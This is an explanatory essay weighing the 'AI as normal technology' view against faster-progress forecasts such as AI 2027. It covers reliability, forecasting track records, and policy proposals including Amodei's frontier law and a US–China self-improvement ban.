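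An AI that runs errands has to get every step right, every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but only 86 per cent consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Even rare errors add up over many steps. If booking a flight takes 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, without noticing its mistakes, it will fail nearly one booking in five. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind.

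### Who underestimated progress

Todd's review of 18 months of AI forecasts concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most people, yet he predicted a score of only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year.

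For 2025 alone, however, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters overshot. In one survey, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 per cent. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, an AI newsletter, made both mistakes too, and noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite ones, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness.

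Forecasters have consistently underestimated revenue, but their errors on benchmarks changed direction. Revenue is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than test scores are, because customers are paying to use real products. It doesn't refute their view, since a few heavy users can spend a lot while most workplaces hardly change, which is roughly what the adoption surveys found.

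Todd's ranking suggests that events so far have fallen between the forecasts of the experts and those of the company leaders. Like the leaders, the *AI 2027* team expected slightly too much but came closer than the superforecasters did. Anthropic may soon be a clear case of a company that expected too much. It had forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would prove clearly false by mid-2027.

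### Whether fast progress counts against the normal technology view

Disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 made many people more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view in September 2025. The two replied that these new supporters might have misunderstood it. AI as Normal Technology predicts slow change, even if AI keeps improving rapidly, because products, habits and institutions take time to develop. A disappointing model therefore doesn't support their view, nor would "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" undermine it.

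This is consistent and, for benchmarks, correct. An event that is equally likely under two theories isn't evidence for either, so if both sides thought AI was equally likely to beat the benchmarks, someone who gave the rapid-impact view a 30 per cent chance in 2025 should still give it 30 per cent after AI beats them. An event should change this person's estimate only if it is more likely under one view than the other. If it had an 80 per cent chance under the rapid-impact view and a 20 per cent chance under the normal technology view, the estimate should rise to about 63 per cent.

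The reply doesn't cover every breakthrough, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about what AI will be able to do. They hold that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory. If a company released a system that could learn an unfamiliar job as fast as a talented recruit, that claim would be wrong even if the economy hadn't yet changed. The early failure of the prediction about discovery should worry them a little for the same reason. Both sides made that prediction, but the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", because its own dates for strong AGI were not much later.

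Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes make their view sound impossible to test. They call their main claim, that AI affects society only through a long chain of products and adoption, "almost tautological" to anyone who shares their view. They also decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, which they say make sense only to people who already hold the opposing view. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025.

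But Narayanan and Kapoor have made claims that could prove false. Besides their bets on forecasting and persuasion, they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into a warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform a field. This could provide the best test of their views. Suppose agents became good enough to handle insurance claims in 2027. If people were still handling most claims in 2032, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that barriers outside the technology slow its adoption. If agents were handling nearly all claims by 2028, that would be strong evidence against it.

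theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blogger's reply to the normal technology view, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people do. If it can, any new job that AI creates will go to AI as well. The blogger also suggests a way round the need for real-world learning, which is to pay enough people to record themselves at work and train on the recordings. That could be much faster than waiting for each industry to adopt AI. But a recording shows only what one worker did, and an AI often has to try something different to find out whether it would have worked.

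Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Their theory might then look sound until shortly before strong AGI arrived, leaving people little time to change their plans.

### How policy follows from belief

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are disagreements about whether AI is normal. If AI will soon improve itself, governments have to act before the damage appears. If it will spread like electricity, they can deal with problems as they emerge, and severe restrictions would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. Thompson cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60 per cent.

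Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, belongs to the first camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law for the leading AI companies with five main parts:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test the models;
- evaluators would work inside the companies;
- the government could block risky training;
- companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

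Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues would go much further. Under their "AI 2040" plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported before its release in July, the United States and China would ban rapid AI self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. If the deal collapsed, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could use the extra computing power to race ahead. The team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even under the plan the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent, so recommending it makes sense only if the alternatives are worse.

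Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restrictions could leave AI in the hands of a few companies and keep useful tools from everyone else. In May 2026, they added that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they expect AI to be harder to contain.

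They don't treat every government measure as drastic. In the May essay, they called limits on chip exports "modest" and said that voluntary testing before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. Amodei's outside tests are fairly mild by the standard of their objections to extraordinary measures, and his plan goes through the normal process because he proposes a law. The power to block training is much harder for them to accept, since the government would be acting on a prediction.

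### Measures both sides accept

In the joint essay, the two teams agreed on a good deal of policy despite their different forecasts:

- Companies should say what safety measures they take, and independent auditors should test models both during training and at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI well enough to track it.
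- Current AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment, but everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.

Both teams also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people get the benefits and learn about the risks. Kokotajlo wishes AI companies would automate other people's jobs first and their own last. One rule he suggests would make them use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike this restriction, though they share the aim of getting AI into ordinary use.

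Although only one of the teams expects an intelligence explosion, both think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and both want companies to tell the public quickly about new abilities and safety incidents. The first three parts of Amodei's plan are close to this shared list. The list does not include the power to block training or the compulsory wait, which are the parts of his plan that would slow a company down.
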